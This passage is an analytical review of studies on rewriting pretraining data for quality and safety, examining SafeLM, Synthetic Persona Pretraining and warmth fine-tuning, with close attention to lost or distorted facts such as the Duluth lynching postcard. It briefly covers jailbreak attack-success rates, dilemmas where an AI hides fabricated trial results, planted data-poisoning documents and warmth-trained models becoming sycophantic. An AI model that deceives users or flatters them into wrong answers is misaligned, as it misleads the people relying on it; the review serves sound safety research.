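Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting prompts in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, which allows a closer look at recall. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. In the standard setup, half of the tokens came from well-rated web pages and half from rewrites of such pages by Gemma 3 1B, a small generator. Only the rewriting prompt differed between the trained models.

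One of their tests was TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Here it tests closed-book recall, meaning the model answers from what it has learned, with no document to consult.

| Training text | TriviaQA score |
| --- | --- |
| Original pages only | 11.6 |
| Half original, half passages of extracted knowledge | 10.5 |
| Half original, half summaries | 10.8 |
| Half original, half Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 11.8 |
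| Half original, half condensed versions | 12.6 |
| Half original, half FAQs | 13.5 |
| Half original, half tutorials | 14.4 |
| Half original, half maths problems | 14.5 |
| Half original, half tables, each with a question and answer | 15.5 |

The prompt for extracted knowledge instructed the generator not to add or alter details, but it produced the worst score in the table. It also instructed the generator to disregard anything without useful facts, which may have removed too much. Summaries are short and omit facts by design. When a prompt produced too little text, the researchers repeated samples to reach the same total, so training on short rewrites may also have covered fewer facts and repeated them more often.

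Maths problems surprisingly help a model answer trivia questions, even though a generator that turns a page about a museum into a sum about ticket prices has presumably dropped most of the museum's history. The rewrites may teach the model to give short, definite answers, which would raise its score on facts it had already learned from the original pages. But the models saw three worked examples before each question, which should have shown them what kind of answer to give, so the experiment doesn't settle why the maths problems helped.

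Much of the TriviaQA score also seems to come from the original pages. When Niklaus and colleagues removed them and trained only on rewrites, the score fell by 3.5 points for tables, 2.4 for tutorials, 2.4 for FAQs and 0.2 for maths problems. Training on Cosmopedia, an older corpus that a model wrote from scratch instead of rewriting pages, gave a score of only 2.3.

Readers can catch one mistake in the paper's sample rewrites without seeing the source. Four of the samples come from a page about Paul Revere Williams, a Black architect who worked in Los Angeles. The maths version gives 1980 as the year he died, but the table version lists Ellen DeGeneres and Andy Garcia among his clients, and the tutorial also names DeGeneres as a client. She was 22 in 1980 and not yet famous. A likely explanation is that the original page named her as a later owner of one of his houses, and the generator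 merged two lists. The paper doesn't print the original page, so the mistake could already have been there.

Tables had the highest recall score of any format, so a format can score well even when its pages contain errors of this kind. A test of common trivia is unlikely to include a question about who commissioned a house from Williams. In the study's main comparison of generator sizes, data from a generator with one billion parameters also led to a better average score than data from one with 27 billion. SmolLM2, the generator whose data worked best, wrote complete solutions for only 68% of a sample of maths problems, while another generator whose data worked less well followed the instructions every time. Developers who choose a generator by test scores are therefore not selecting for fidelity, and may end up with a less reliable one.

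### How SafeLM chose the pages to rewrite

Maini and colleagues applied the same technique for a moral purpose in SafeLM. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and scored each page for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample using a written rubric. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the whole collection, and each page received the higher of their two scores because the researchers preferred false alarms to missed harm. On a test sample, the classifiers flagged 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored at 1 or above, along with some harmless pages.

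What happened next depended on the score:

- Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were.
- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3.
- Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The same generator then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which the researchers call moral education.

A generator that follows this rubric rewrites a good deal of ordinary history and journalism along with the hateful forum posts. A page gets 2 points for a brief, indirect mention of political or religious beliefs or of a controversial topic. It gets 3 for depictions of moderate violence or a brief mention of weapons or crimes, and 4 for detailed references to illegal activities. Read literally, these rules give most newspaper reports about an election at least 2 and most accounts of a battle at least 3. A thorough report of a fraud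 trial could score 4 and lose nearly all its content, because the refusal dialogue keeps only enough to make up a harmful request.

Choosing pages by score also concentrates the rewriting on particular subjects. If a generator rewrites a random tenth of all pages, a fact it drops from one page will usually still be on others. But if it rewrites pages because they mention a lynching, it will rewrite most of the pages about any particular lynching, and a detail it tends to drop could disappear from nearly all of them. The safe pages that stay in the corpus are about other subjects, so they can't supply the missing detail.

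### What the prompts asked for

The rewriting prompts specify material for middle school students (roughly ages 11 to 14). The generator received one of several formats at random, including a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a conversation between a parent and child, and a YouTube Kids video. In most formats, the generator must keep all the core ideas, remove or rephrase harmful, traumatic or propaganda-like content, make every sentence safe even when read in isolation, and explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive. Most formats also call for a positive or constructive ending.

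These instructions can conflict. Suppose a page says, "In the 1830s many planters argued that slavery was good for the people they enslaved." The sentence is accurate and important for understanding the period, but somebody could quote it to make slavery sound respectable. A careful rewrite could say that many planters "wrongly argued" this, which keeps the fact and makes the sentence safer. A less careful one might drop the planters' argument as propaganda. Both rewrites would follow the prompt, but only the first would leave a model able to explain what the planters believed.

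The required positive ending makes no claim about the past, since the parent and child only have to agree that understanding difficult subjects helps people make kinder choices. The risk of distortion is greater when a generator draws a hopeful ending from the story itself, because the text may suggest that the culprits were sorry or that a court punished them.

Maini and colleagues knew that omissions were a problem. Their first prompt asked Llama 3.1 70B to summarise the main points and avoid explicit details, and the results were "overly sanitized" and often left out critical details. A second prompt asked for a disclaimer and an educational context. It improved the context, but the text was sometimes too wordy and still omitted key points. The best version asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud, and told the generator to retain as much knowledge as possible. The researchers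 also had GPT-4o write model answers and asked it how to change the prompt to lose fewer facts.

The final prompt seems better than the first, but the researchers judged the improvement by reading examples and don't report how many facts the rewrites lost under the final prompts. For the final generation they also used the 8B model, which is smaller than the model that skipped details at the start.

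### The Duluth postcard

The paper illustrates the method with a web page about a postcard. On June 15, 1920, a white mob in Duluth, Minnesota, broke into the city jail, seized three Black circus workers, Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie, and killed them. A photograph of the bodies became a postcard. The page consists of a short caption for the postcard and leftover text from the website. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about the picture.

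| Caption on the original page | Printed part of the rewrite |
| --- | --- |
| The postcard shows a lynching | Same; the parent explains that people called such acts lynchings |
| It happened in 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| It happened in Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| The victims were Black | "some people"; the parent later mentions racism |
| Two victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground | "some people hanging from trees" |
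| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States | Nothing, except that the picture was on a postcard |
| Nothing about motives | Racism, and a lack of understanding and respect for people who are different |

Of the six claims in the caption, the printed part of the rewrite fully preserves only the first. It also falsely adds trees. The mob hanged the three men from a light pole in the middle of the city, one block from the jail. The caption mentions neither a pole nor trees, so the generator presumably added the trees because they appear in so many accounts of other lynchings. Theory predicts this sort of error, in which a generator that lacks a detail fills in the usual one and a rare case begins to look like the common case.

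In the rewrite's favour, the paper prints only the beginning of the dialogue and notes that it continues, so the year, the place and the souvenirs may come up later. The child is also the one who mentions trees, and children misremember pictures. A novelist could use that mistake to good effect. But the parent doesn't correct it in the printed part, and a model that learns to predict the next word will become a little more likely to put trees in this picture, whoever is speaking. This is also a single example, so it can't provide an error rate. The researchers chose it to show the method working, so it probably isn't among the worst of the rewrites.

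The lost sentence about souvenirs may matter more than the trees, because it is the only part of the caption that shows what other people thought of such killings at the time. If lynching postcards sold well, many people either approved or didn't much mind. The rewrite replaces this with "some people", who "didn't believe" that everyone is equal. A reader of the rewrite could conclude that a few cruel people did it and everyone else was horrified. Across thousands of pages, changes like this could lead a model to underestimate how widely people accepted a practice we now condemn, which is one form of confusing what is with what ought to be.

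The moral judgement fits the period. Newspapers in Chicago and Minneapolis condemned the killings within days, and Minnesota passed a law against lynching the following year. The parent's explanation is vague, but it would have made sense to many people in 1920. The phrase "people who are different from us" is stranger, because it implies that the family is not Black.

The moral aim didn't require these losses. A rewrite could have read: "This postcard shows the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. Two are still hanging and one is on the ground. Many Americans bought postcards like this as souvenirs. The killings were wrong, and it was cruel to sell pictures of them." This version keeps the caption's claims and states the moral more explicitly than the dialogue does. But it would probably fail the rule that every sentence must be safe in isolation, because the third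 sentence reports something terrible without comment. That rule therefore seems a greater risk to accuracy than the instruction to teach a lesson.

### Attack rates and trivia scores

Maini and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of several versions of the corpus. The table shows each model's attack success rate, measured after identical post-training and the fine-tuning on school mathematics, and its scores for knowledge and reasoning.

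| Training data | Attack success rate | TriviaQA | Average of nine tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pages | 38.8% | 35.2% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | 34.6% | 42.7% |
| Those pages plus rewrites of scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% | 33.0% | 43.5% |
| All of that plus refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 33.3% | 42.9% |

Deleting every flagged page made the model easier to attack, while restoring the pages in rewritten form lowered the rate of successful attacks by 10.2 points. Adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points, to 25.1%, and adding moral education lowered it by another 5.1. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but in its own figures this step gave the smallest of the three reductions. Tagging harmful content and generating text with a method that avoids the tags brought the rate down to about 8%.

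The researchers conclude from the nine-test average that their methods don't harm general ability, but that average is a weak basis for conclusions about facts. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers per question, all four models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%, about what they would get by guessing. On MMLU, which offers four, they scored between 27.1% and 28.8%, only slightly better than guessing. Scores this close to chance have little room to fall. The rise in the average to 43.5% came largely from Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, where a 3.7-point gain added 0.4 points to the average.

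TriviaQA is the most direct test of recall in the set. The model trained on the version with rewrites scored 2.2 points lower on it than the model trained on the raw pages, though its average score was higher. One would expect this pattern if rewriting led the model to learn fewer facts but improved its other skills.

The first question about a gap of 2.2 points is whether it could be luck in the choice of questions. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly

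$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but a widely used version of TriviaQA has about 18,000. With that many questions, $p_1 = 0.352$ and $p_2 = 0.330$ give a standard error of 0.5 points. The gap is more than four times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. It means the first model answered about 400 more questions correctly than the second. If the researchers used only 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and chance could easily explain the 2.2-point gap. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller in either case, because the formula assumes that the models answered different questions, when they actually answered the same ones.

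On the larger question set, the 1.6-point drop from the safe pages alone to the version with rewrites is also unlikely to be due to chance. This result is more surprising because the rewrites cover wars, crimes and politics, which the safe pages mostly leave out, so they should have added facts. The 0.6-point drop from raw pages to safe pages is small enough to be due to chance, as is the 0.3-point rise after the researchers added refusals and moral education.

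### Why the cause is still open

The standard error covers only the choice of questions. Two models can also differ because of the random numbers that set their starting parameters and the order in which they read the corpus. The paper gives one score for each version and no measure of how much repeated runs would vary. If the TriviaQA scores of models trained on identical text had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, or 1.5 with the error from the questions included, and a gap of 2.2 would be unremarkable. Researchers could measure this variation by training three or four models on each version, but that would take a lot of computing. In their later study of the same kind of model, Sam and colleagues used 32 high-end processors for six or seven days per run, or about 5,000 processor-hours.

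Even if the drop is real, moral guidance may have had little to do with it. The version with rewrites differs from the raw corpus in at least three other ways, any of which could lower a trivia score. It leaves out the pages with scores of 4 and 5. It replaces prose for adults with scripts for children, who need simpler words and fewer names and dates, so a script about volcanoes might lose as many facts as one about a massacre. It also includes about 100 billion tokens of conversation and explanation, which must replace other text if the length of training is fixed.

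The experiments on quality suggest that this is a serious possibility. SafeLM's version with rewrites scored about 6% lower on TriviaQA than the version trained on raw text. In the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, which used no moral instructions, training on summaries lowered the score by about 7% and training on extracted knowledge by about 10%. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies differ in model size, length of training and source text, but they show that ordinary rewriting can produce a drop of this size.

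As in the invented corpus earlier, a general test could miss damage to a few subjects. If 5% of the questions concern subjects that the generator rewrote, and recall on those falls by 10 points, the overall score falls by half a point. With 18,000 questions, that is one standard error, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

A developer who wanted the safety gains with less risk to the facts could consider the other half of SafeLM's recipe, refusals and moral education. Together they lowered the attack rate by 13.6 points, and the TriviaQA score didn't fall any further. They replace the most harmful pages and leave milder history pages alone. But the researchers added them only after the rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work alongside an unaltered corpus.

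### The timing study points the other way

Sam and colleagues reused SafeLM's datasets to study the timing of interventions. Their models trained only on safe pages until the interventions began, except for one that trained only on safe pages throughout. The models' TriviaQA scores were as follows.

| When the interventions began | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- |
| At the start | 12.7% |
| After 20% of training | 10.0% |
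| After 60% of training | 5.8% |
| Never (safe pages only) | 6.0% |

Here, the model trained on the rewritten text from the start scored more than twice as high on recall as the model that never saw it. In SafeLM's own results, however, the model trained on the safe pages alone did slightly better than the one trained on the version with rewrites.

The way the researchers asked the questions may be part of the explanation. The first model in the timing study followed nearly the same recipe as SafeLM's final version, which scored 33.3%, so the 20-point difference between them probably comes mostly from the test. Sam and colleagues gave their models no worked examples. Without them, a base model may follow a question with another question or a paragraph of chat, and score zero on a fact it has learned. SafeLM's rewrites contain many exchanges in which children ask questions and adults answer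 them, so they could teach a model to reply. In that case, the timing study measured the models' tendency to answer questions as well as their knowledge.

This doesn't fit all of the scores. The model that switched after 60% of training still had 240 billion tokens to go, including plenty of dialogues. That should have been more than enough to learn that answers follow questions, or to learn some facts if that was mainly what the rewrites supplied. Yet it did no better than the model that never switched. Perhaps a late start leaves a habit too weak to show on this test, or one of the four runs was unusual. Each score again comes from a single model.

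The design also can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, because the model that started earliest also read the most rewritten text. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem when discussing their safety results. They also trained no model on raw pages, so the study can suggest that rewritten pages are better for recall than no pages on the same subjects, but it can't show how they compare with the originals, which is the comparison that matters to a developer deciding whether to rewrite.

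They suggest that early interventions may improve "calibration", by which they mean how well the model's tag for harmful content matches content that is actually harmful. Neither this study nor SafeLM tested for any of the three suspected harms.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The missing comparison would use the same kind of control as *Constitutional adapters*. Researchers would take the pages that SafeLM rewrote and produce two new versions of each, with the same generator and the same formats for children. The generator would follow the moral instructions for one version and only an instruction to explain the subject clearly for the other. They would then train several models on each version and several on the original pages, keeping the rest of the corpus identical. Comparing models trained on the originals with those trained on the plain rewrites would show the effect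 of rewriting for children, and comparing models trained on the two kinds of rewrite would show the effect of the moral aim.

The questions should come from the pages that changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 35% to 32% at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 3,900 questions on those subjects, or somewhat fewer if all the models answer the same ones. That figure again accounts only for chance variation from the choice of questions, so the repeated runs would still be necessary. Some questions should concern facts that fit badly with a moral lesson, such as how many people bought the postcards or how lightly the courts punished the mob in Duluth. Three men went to prison for rioting there, none of them for more than 15 months, and nobody was ever convicted of murder. A model biased by its training toward just outcomes would overstate these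 punishments.

An audit of the text would cost far less, because the original web pages and the rewritten versions, which Maini and colleagues released as a dataset called SafeWeb, are both public. Human readers could compare a random sample of 400 rewritten pages with their sources and mark every omission, alteration, invention and change in how strongly a claim is stated. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate the share of pages with a serious error to within about five percentage points. The readers could also record whether the lost facts were mostly ones that complicated the moral, as the souvenirs did.

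## Pretraining experiments that leave the text intact and add commentary or documents

If SafeLM's generator had left the Duluth caption alone and added its explanation underneath, the model would still have read the year, the city and the sentence about souvenirs. Several groups have trained models on text that keeps the original and adds commentary. The most detailed experiment is Synthetic Persona Pretraining, which Minder and colleagues published in full in August 2026. It reports good results on values and reassuring but limited evidence on facts.

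### How Synthetic Persona Pretraining works

The corpus contains 500 billion tokens in roughly 500 million documents. The researchers scored each document with SafeLM's harm classifier, then selected every document that scored 3 or more, plus an equal volume of lower-scoring text chosen at random. The selection came to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. For each one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a first-person reflection that averaged 53 tokens, or about two sentences. The reflections cite articles by number from a constitution that the researchers wrote for the purpose. Together, the reflections make up only 0.55% of the training text.

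Minder and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on the full 500 billion. At each size they compared an untreated model, a filtered model that did not learn from the harmful documents, and three models trained with reflections. The training data included reflections throughout pretraining for one model (the early model), only during midtraining, the closing stage, for another (the late model), and in both for the third. All five models then received the same post-training.

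Each reflection follows a marker token at a random point in its document. To keep the reflection from affecting how the model learns the rest of the document, the researchers prevented the model from attending to it when predicting the text after it, and numbered that text's positions as though the reflection weren't there. If a reflection after the second sentence about Varnholt calls the soldiers' attack unprovoked, the model still learns to predict the third sentence, which contains the governor's claim about who fired first, from the first two sentences alone.

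The pipeline caps each selected document at 1,920 tokens, so a long history of a massacre would lose its later pages. This truncation affects all five models equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but it removes facts that a developer could keep.

### When the harm score is wrong

Leaving the page unchanged also limits the damage from a wrong harm score, and wrong scores were common. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck 975 documents that the classifier had given the maximum score of 5. Claude confirmed the score for only 2.7% of them and rated 61% as benign. The false alarms included spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Of the documents the classifier had scored 3, 85% received a lower score from Claude.

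Under this method, a false alarm adds one pointless sentence. SafeLM's recipe would turn the same safety data sheet into a refusal dialogue and lose nearly all its information about the chemical. SafeLM drew on a different collection of web pages, where the classifier may have been more accurate. Still, the limited damage from false alarms is one of the strongest practical arguments for commentary, because it doesn't depend on the generator being careful.

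### Results on values

The researchers measured values mainly with two sets of multiple-choice questions. ConstitutionEval has 678 scenarios, each with four options, only one of which fits the constitution. In one scenario, a town wants more households to pledge to compost food scraps. The right answer is to publish the real figures and let people decide, and one wrong answer is to hang door tags that shame households that don't take part. The early 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% and the untreated one 55.2%, and the gap was about 18 points on the hardest third of the questions. Adding the reflections only in midtraining had very little effect.

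The other set consists of dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions, such as reporting fabricated results in a drug trial or hiding them so that patients keep the drug. The early model chose a risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the untreated model. Minder and colleagues rechecked the labels that mark actions as risky, found that only 42.8% were clearly correct, and kept only the correctly labelled dilemmas. The gap was 2.2 points with the smaller models, so this benefit seems to need more training, a larger model or both.

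The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the untreated model ranked learning and creativity highest. This ranking is weak evidence of factual accuracy, because a model may strongly prefer to tell the truth about a drug trial and still get the year of the trial wrong.

### Persona binding

Minder and colleagues use "persona" to mean the traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's texts. A base model learns to imitate many speakers, and the reflections add one more, who always appears after the marker. The researchers used 300,000 example conversations for persona binding, the post-training step that attaches the assistant to this speaker. The generator that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers and was given the same constitution to follow.

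Most of the benefit appears only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the early model scored 52.1% on ConstitutionEval and the untreated one 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Post-training widened the gap from 2.8 points to 11.5 on ConstitutionEval and from 2.8 to 18.2 on the dilemmas. When the researchers kept the same prompts but used ordinary answers from existing datasets, the early model lost its particular advantage on the dilemmas. Matching the marker token made little difference, so the style and content of the answers seem to matter more than the format.

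Another experiment tested whether the assistant can use something it learned only from the reflections. The researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, trained on the rest, and asked questions that called for that article. The early model still cited the article, at 21% of the rate it reached after full post-training. The untreated model never cited it, because it had never seen the article.

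For facts, this result is a warning. In the earlier formula for marked commentary, $\beta$ was the share of answers in which the assistant writes like the marked speaker. If factual habits carried over as readily as these citations, $\beta$ would be 0.21 and the assistant would flatly blame the soldiers in

$$0.21 \times 100\% + 0.79 \times 10\% = 28.9\%$$

of its answers, up from 10% with no attachment. This is only an illustration, because citing an article is different from asserting a fact, and post-training may transfer one more easily than the other. But the marker clearly does not keep the content of the reflections away from the assistant. The method would be useless if it did.

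### Changing one part of the recipe

Minder and colleagues also trained variants of the 1.7-billion-parameter early model, each with one change. At this size, the standard version scored 37% on ConstitutionEval, compared with 26% for the untreated model and 25% expected from guessing.

| Change to the standard early model | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reflections in the third person | ConstitutionEval score close to the untreated model's |
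| Plain summaries instead of reflections | ConstitutionEval score close to the untreated model's |
| Reflections at the end of the document | Clearly lower on ConstitutionEval, slightly better on the dilemmas, marginally easier to attack |
| No training on the text of harmful documents, only on their reflections | ConstitutionEval score close to the untreated model's |

The failure of the summaries suggests that adding machine-written text isn't enough to instil values. The summary model could also be a useful control for facts. It and the standard model were both trained on added text from the same generator, but only the standard model was trained on moral commentary, so a difference in their trivia scores would point to the moral content. The study compared them on values, attacks and refusals, but not on trivia.

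Placing the reflection at the end lets the generator read the whole document before commenting, which should prevent some mistakes, but the resulting model follows the constitution less well. A developer might try to get both benefits by showing the generator the whole page and still inserting the reflection in the middle. But if the reflection mentions things from later on the page, the model would learn to assert details that the preceding text doesn't support, and so to hallucinate. To prevent this, the generator would have to use the later text only to avoid mistakes.

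The harmful group includes war reporting and accounts of crimes, and a cautious developer might prefer a model that reads these pages without learning to reproduce them. The last row shows that this precaution lost most of the gain in values in this experiment, so there was no reason to lose the facts as well.

### The generator's instructions

The instructions for writing reflections are fairly careful about facts. The generator must refer to actual content, "never invent details", and not guess what comes next. It must distinguish a text that endorses harm from one that only depicts or reports it, and reason about values without lecturing. It should describe the tension where values conflict, and where reasonable people disagree, it should describe the disagreement instead of taking a side. For a harmless text, it should write one very short sentence.

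Some of the other rules work against this care. Each reflection must open with a specific entity, claim or detail from the text, which keeps the comments from being generic but also makes the generator restate claims. Belem and colleagues found that models often raise the certainty of a claim when they restate it, and the instructions don't require the generator to keep a source's hedges. The generator also isn't allowed to mention that the text is incomplete. This is sensible, since the researchers' own pipeline creates the break. But when the generator comments on the first two sentences about Varnholt, it can't disclose that it was given only part of the account, which would be the most honest hedge available.

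The quality checks had similar gaps. Six of the researchers reviewed 83 reflections and then tuned another model, Kimi K2.5, to judge reflections as they did. Its accept-or-reject decisions matched theirs about 80% of the time. The judge scored relevance, specificity, use of the constitution, and voice. Invented details lowered the specificity score, but there was no separate score for unjustified increases in certainty.

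In a test on 5,000 documents, the judge accepted 95.4% of the chosen generator's reflections. Minder and colleagues used the judge to select the generator and improve the prompts, but they do not describe using it to screen the full run. At the same rejection rate, about 2.4 million of the full run's 51.4 million reflections would have failed. Missing citations were the most common cause of rejection, so this figure does not estimate how many reflections contain false claims, and nobody has published such an estimate.

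### No rule about dates

These instructions distinguish fiction, satire, news, marketing and educational text, but none of them mentions when the source was written or what period it describes.

The constitution itself is modern. Its article on human rights refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which dates from 1948, and other articles require informed consent, due process and democratic participation. One note says that drug use and sex work are legal in some jurisdictions and illegal in others, but it doesn't mention that the law within a jurisdiction can also change over time.

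Slavery shows how this could produce a factual error. The constitution lists it among wrongs "condemned across moral and religious traditions worldwide". This is a fair description of the present, but for most of recorded history slavery was legal in much of the world, and many religious authorities defended it. A generator commenting on a Roman farming manual can call slavery a grave wrong without misrepresenting Rome. If it writes that the slave owner violated a universally accepted standard, it invents a Roman consensus against slavery. A model trained on such comments could underestimate how widely people accepted the practice.

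The rule about disagreement doesn't specify whose disagreement counts. Americans disagreed bitterly about slavery in 1835, but reasonable people today do not. A generator could follow the rule by either reporting the 1835 dispute or ignoring it. It would help, with almost no downside, to also instruct the generator to present a standard as its own and attribute it to people in the text only when the text supports this.

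### Reflections on historical and political texts

In 2026, Minder and colleagues released *reflection sample 2k*, a set of 2,000 annotated documents drawn from the ten million they used for the smaller models. The dataset's page displays eleven of them, which is far too few to estimate how often errors occur, but they show what the instructions produce.

One document, publicity for a television series about women warriors, mentions the execution of Joan of Arc. The classifier gave the document a harm score of 3. The reflection says that the execution raises physical safety considerations and that the page presents "historical victimization" without promoting violence. The reflection isn't anachronistic, because it makes no claim about what her judges believed or should have known. It is also so bland that it is hard to see what a model could learn from it.

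One source text in *reflection sample 2k* is an English translation of a Jataka, a traditional Buddhist tale about one of the Buddha's previous lives. A corrupt headman accuses thirty innocent men, and the king orders elephants to trample them without holding an inquiry. The reflection condemns the headman, as the tale itself does, and sees "the breakdown of lawful governance". But "breakdown" implies that the kingdom had a working rule of law which the king broke, and in a story where the king's word is law this is at best a guess. The elephants then refuse to trample the men, and the king questions the men and learns the truth. The reflection appears to come before this point, so it doesn't take the king's change of heart into account.

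The comment on a newspaper report from the Bosnian war notes that foreign fighters have arrived with anti-tank rockets, cites the danger to life, and takes no side. A comment on an opinion piece by Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, is less careful. Reich argues that the Democrats must defeat a would-be tyrant, and the comment begins by saying "I recognize the immediate stakes for democratic norms". The word "recognize" implies that the stakes are real, so the comment accepts Reich's premise, although the same sentence goes on to attribute a further warning to him. "Reich believes that democratic norms are at stake" would have followed the rule about disagreement much better.

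One reflection questions a web page's claim that daratumumab treats something called Hallermann's syndrome, and objects to the page's lack of hedging. The doubt is justified, since daratumumab is a cancer drug used mainly for multiple myeloma. But the model still trains on the false claim, because this method leaves the source unchanged. A good rewriter could have removed the error, though a poor one might have repeated it more fluently and without a warning.

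### Factual tests and a small drop

Minder and colleagues tested their base models on TriviaQA, MMLU and several tests of science and common sense. Scores were broadly similar across the five models at both sizes, which makes a large loss of general knowledge unlikely. This is better evidence than SafeLM provides, because the untreated and early models saw the same documents in the same order and differed only in the reflections.

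The tests after post-training were weaker for this purpose. They still included MMLU and some science questions but not TriviaQA, the main recall test, even though habits learned from the reflections are most likely to appear in the assistant. None of the tests focused on the subjects covered in the reflections.

The researchers didn't measure calibration. They could compute each model's expected calibration error without further training, because the models assign a probability to each possible answer in MMLU. The calibration of the assistant's wording would need a separate test.

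At the larger size, the two models that saw reflections in midtraining showed a small drop in general capability, but the smaller models did not. Minder and colleagues suggest the drop could be random variation or a trade-off in which the model uses capacity for the persona at the expense of factual knowledge.

A capacity problem could affect only the larger models, because they were trained on about 167 tokens of text per parameter and the smaller ones on only 59, so the larger models had more to store relative to their size. A stronger objection to the capacity explanation is that the early model had also learned the persona, and held its values more firmly than the late model, yet the researchers report no such drop for it. This suggests that the cause was either chance or something about midtraining itself. In the models with late reflections, midtraining ran for about 73,000 steps instead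 of 25,000, and many of those steps used documents where only the reflection counted towards the loss. But midtraining was similarly extended for the small models, and they showed no drop, so the midtraining explanation is also uncertain. With only one training run per version, the data aren't enough to tell whether capacity, chance or midtraining caused the drop.

The training mix also contains documents that could be used for a more direct test. The researchers planted 60,000 documents to study data poisoning and belief, including some about invented worlds with their own fictional science, and added reflections to varying shares of them. They later dropped the study, but the documents stayed in the mix, and the trained models are public. Questions about the invented science could test whether the reflections change the models' answers or how confidently they are stated.

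### Tags, verdicts and whole documents

Shorter comments leave less room for factual errors. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), which reports the earliest experiments of this kind, tagged training text as "good" or "bad", and the developer then supplied the "good" tag whenever the model wrote. This reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, but the models were tiny by current standards, and the work is now mainly of historical interest. A one-word tag can't misstate a fact such as who fired first, but it could still affect which facts the model produces. If a scoring program marks hateful quotations as bad, a model that always writes with the "good" tag may leave them out of its account of a pogrom, even though it has learned them.

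Li and colleagues argue that safe training text is not enough, because a model can combine harmless knowledge into harmful behaviour. Their short verdicts are meant to teach the model to monitor the text so far. These verdicts make almost no claims about events, so they seem less likely than reflections to distort facts. But a developer who wants the model to understand why something is wrong will need longer commentary.

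Whole documents have the most room for giving reasons, but also for introducing mistakes. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, and the model's misalignment score fell from 45% to 9%. Its average score on standard capability tests fell by a few percentage points at most. Like SafeLM's average, this one doesn't show whether the model lost facts or some other skill.

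When the added documents are about AI systems, this method works by presenting desired behaviour as actual behaviour. The documents describe AI systems doing what their developers want, and the model becomes more likely to behave that way because it has read that AI systems do. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 accounts of an AI in a dilemma, and the AI behaves well in 400 of them. Adding 1,000 accounts of good behaviour raises the share from 40% to 70%. A model that learns this frequency may behave better, but it may also tell users that AI systems are more trustworthy than they are. Labelling the new documents as fiction or as statements of intent would reduce this distortion, though it might also weaken the effect on behaviour.

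The experiment in *Helpfulness Hurts* (April 2026) was much smaller, with about 2,700 documents on compassion. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would total a thousandth as much text as Minder and colleagues' reflections, so they could hardly affect a model's knowledge of unrelated subjects such as medieval trade. Any damage would be to the model's beliefs about animals, where a few thousand documents with the same slant might outweigh more careful sources. The documents could avoid this by arguing that hurting fish is wrong without exaggerating how much scientists know about what fish feel.

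## Fine-tuning experiments on values, tone and factual accuracy

Fine-tuning on even a few thousand rewritten chat answers has made existing models noticeably worse at trivia and medical questions. Fine-tuning is inexpensive, so researchers can run controls that the pretraining experiments mostly lack. The drawback is that these experiments start with a model that has already learned its facts from ordinary text.

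### Training for warmth

The most careful of these experiments concerns tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's answers in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation of the user. They also told GPT-4o to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy of each answer. The procedure closely resembles rewriting text to carry values, except that it adds friendliness instead of a moral lesson.

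The researchers fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They asked each model the same questions before and after training.

| Test | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinfo (requests to promote conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
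| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

After controlling for the model and the test, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap was larger when the question came with personal remarks. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

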